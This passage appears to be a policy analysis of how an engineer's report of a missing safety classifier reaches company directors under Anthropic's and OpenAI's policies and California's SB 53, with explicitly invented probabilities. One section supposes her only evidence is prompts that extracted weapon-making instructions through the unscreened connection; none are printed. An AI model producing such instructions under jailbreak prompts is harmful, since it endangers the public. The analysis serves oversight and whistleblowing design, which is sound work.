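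Under the minimum combination, nobody can hold the report back, because a non-executive director receives it immediately. She can order the release delayed until 25 April. Meanwhile, the safety committee's own engineer can check whether the customer's connection has a classifier, which might take an afternoon.

| Route | People who can hold the report back | How many answer to the chief executive | Longest delay before a non-executive director must hear of it |
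|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | 2 | 2, presumably | About three months, and then perhaps only as part of an update |
| OpenAI's policy, safety concern | 2 or 3 | All of them, presumably | No limit |
| SB 53 alone | At least 1 | Probably all of them | About three months on the ordinary reading |
| Minimum combination | 0 | 0 | None |

SB 53 also applies to OpenAI, so if the engineer counts as a covered employee, the law would in practice limit the delay there to about three months.

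Company practice may be better than these rules suggest, particularly at Anthropic, which has added reporting channels since December 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might phone an outside director the same evening, and OpenAI's Compliance team might send every complaint about Sam Altman directly to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. An employee who has seen reports handled this way has better evidence than the table, but few employees see what happens to a colleague's confidential report.

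### Quarterly updates and a ten-day deadline

If the company updated its directors on 31 March and next updates them on 30 June, the directors would learn of the missing classifier 86 days after the engineer reported it and 76 days after the release.

If board updates are 91 days apart and the release comes ten days after her report, a report filed on a random day has about an 11% chance (10 divided by 91) of being followed by an update before the release. Anthropic would have to tell its board before the next update if it substantiated her report and found a material safety risk, but the officer would have to reach that conclusion within ten days for the directors to hear before the release.

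SB 53's wording might allow an even longer wait. A company that shared reports on 1 April and then on 30 September would have shared them once in each quarter, but the engineer's report would have gone unshared for 178 days. A court might well reject that timetable as too convenient, but the Act sets no maximum interval.

A late update can still be useful. Most of these models run on the developer's own servers, so in June the directors could still order the classifier switched on or the model withdrawn. By then the customer would have had unscreened access for eleven weeks. If the company had published the model's weights, the directors could not recall the copies.

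### The chance that the report arrives

All the probabilities below are invented. They are useful for comparing arrangements, not for estimating how any company behaves.

Suppose three people must pass the report on in turn, and each does so with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches a non-executive director is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so it fails to arrive almost half the time even though each person is fairly reliable. Training that raised each person's probability to 0.9 would increase the overall chance to 0.73, while removing two of the three people from the route would increase it to 0.80.

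Suppose the engineer also tells an outside evaluator who works inside the company and can go straight to a director. The evaluator passes the report on with probability 0.8 too. If the evaluator's decision is independent of the managers' decisions, the probability that both routes fail is 0.488 × 0.2, or about 0.10, so the report arrives with a probability of about 0.90.

A chief executive who wants the release to go ahead could affect both routes, for instance by telling staff that the matter is closed and reminding the evaluator that the company can end the contract. If there is a 0.3 chance that such pressure blocks both, the report arrives with probability 0.7 × 0.90, or 0.63. Two more evaluators in the same position would raise this to just under 0.70. Adding still more could not raise it above 0.70, because the same pressure would stop them all.

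If the chief executive has no power over the evaluator, his pressure blocks only the managers' route. The report then arrives with probability 0.80 when he applies pressure and 0.90 when he doesn't, which averages 0.87 (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.90). In this example, protecting one evaluator from him raises that average far more than adding several whom he can dismiss.

Relying on the same expert can block both routes, just as pressure can. Compliance and the evaluator might ask the same biologist whether the missing classifier matters, and if she helped write the launch plan, her answer could end the complaint on both routes. The calculation also leaves out delays. If each of the three managers takes four days, the report arrives on 17 April, two days after the release, even if all of them pass it on.

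The director who receives the report may also do nothing. If she acted on half the reports she received, the 0.87 would become a 0.44 chance of any action. MF Global's directors heard their risk officer's warnings and still sided with the chief executive.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt the release. But when OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee might therefore hear management's case for the launch before it reads the engineer's report, or without reading it at all.

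### If the engineer is mistaken

Suppose the business customer is a vaccine laboratory whose researchers need to ask questions that the classifier would block. The company has vetted them and approved an exemption, but the engineer didn't know about it. Anthropic's policy allows such exemptions for trusted users.

Anthropic's route handles this mistake best. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the safety policy, so he may already know about the exemption and could explain it in a few minutes. Since 2026 the engineer has also been able to ask informally before accusing anyone. She would be relying on someone who approved the arrangement, but he could show her the record of the exemption.

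OpenAI's informal review would also suit this case, because a subject-matter expert could resolve it without anyone being investigated. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate would cover her mistake if her belief was reasonable, though she might not be able to enforce that promise. A channel that did only what SB 53 requires could leave her without an answer until the first monthly update, in early May.

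The minimum combination is the most likely to cause an unnecessary delay, because a cautious director could stop the release before anyone told her about the exemption. But the release is still ten days away, so she would probably ask the committee's engineer to look for an exemption first.

### If the only evidence is security-sensitive

In another version of the case, the engineer's only proof is a set of prompts she used to get weapon-making instructions through the unscreened connection. Anyone who read them could repeat what she did, so she shouldn't attach them to an ordinary report.

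The hotlines are a poor place for such material. Anthropic's runs through an outside company, and the link to OpenAI's Integrity Line leads to an outside provider's website. OpenAI treats taking its documents outside its own IT system as misconduct, unless the law protects doing so. A nervous engineer might leave out details for fear of breaking that rule, even though it would be perverse for OpenAI to apply it to its own hotline. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

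A channel that did only what SB 53 requires might circulate the prompts too widely, because the Act makes the company share employees' reports with its officers and directors and has no specific rule about removing dangerous details first. The Act gives reports to the state more protection. It exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider public safety, cybersecurity and national security before sending them to other agencies. The engineer could therefore report to the Attorney General with less fear of a leak, but the Attorney General couldn't order a delay under the Act.

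The minimum combination handles this version best because the evidence never has to leave the company's systems. The engineer writes down where the records are, and the committee's engineer opens them there. The director only needs to know whether the prompts worked and whether a classifier should have blocked them.

An outside auditor could check the same records without receiving a copy. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Amodei has proposed independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI developers. METR already has roughly that access at Anthropic, while SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, has much less. The engineer might therefore find an auditor who could confirm the classifier was missing but would need help judging how dangerous the model's answers were.
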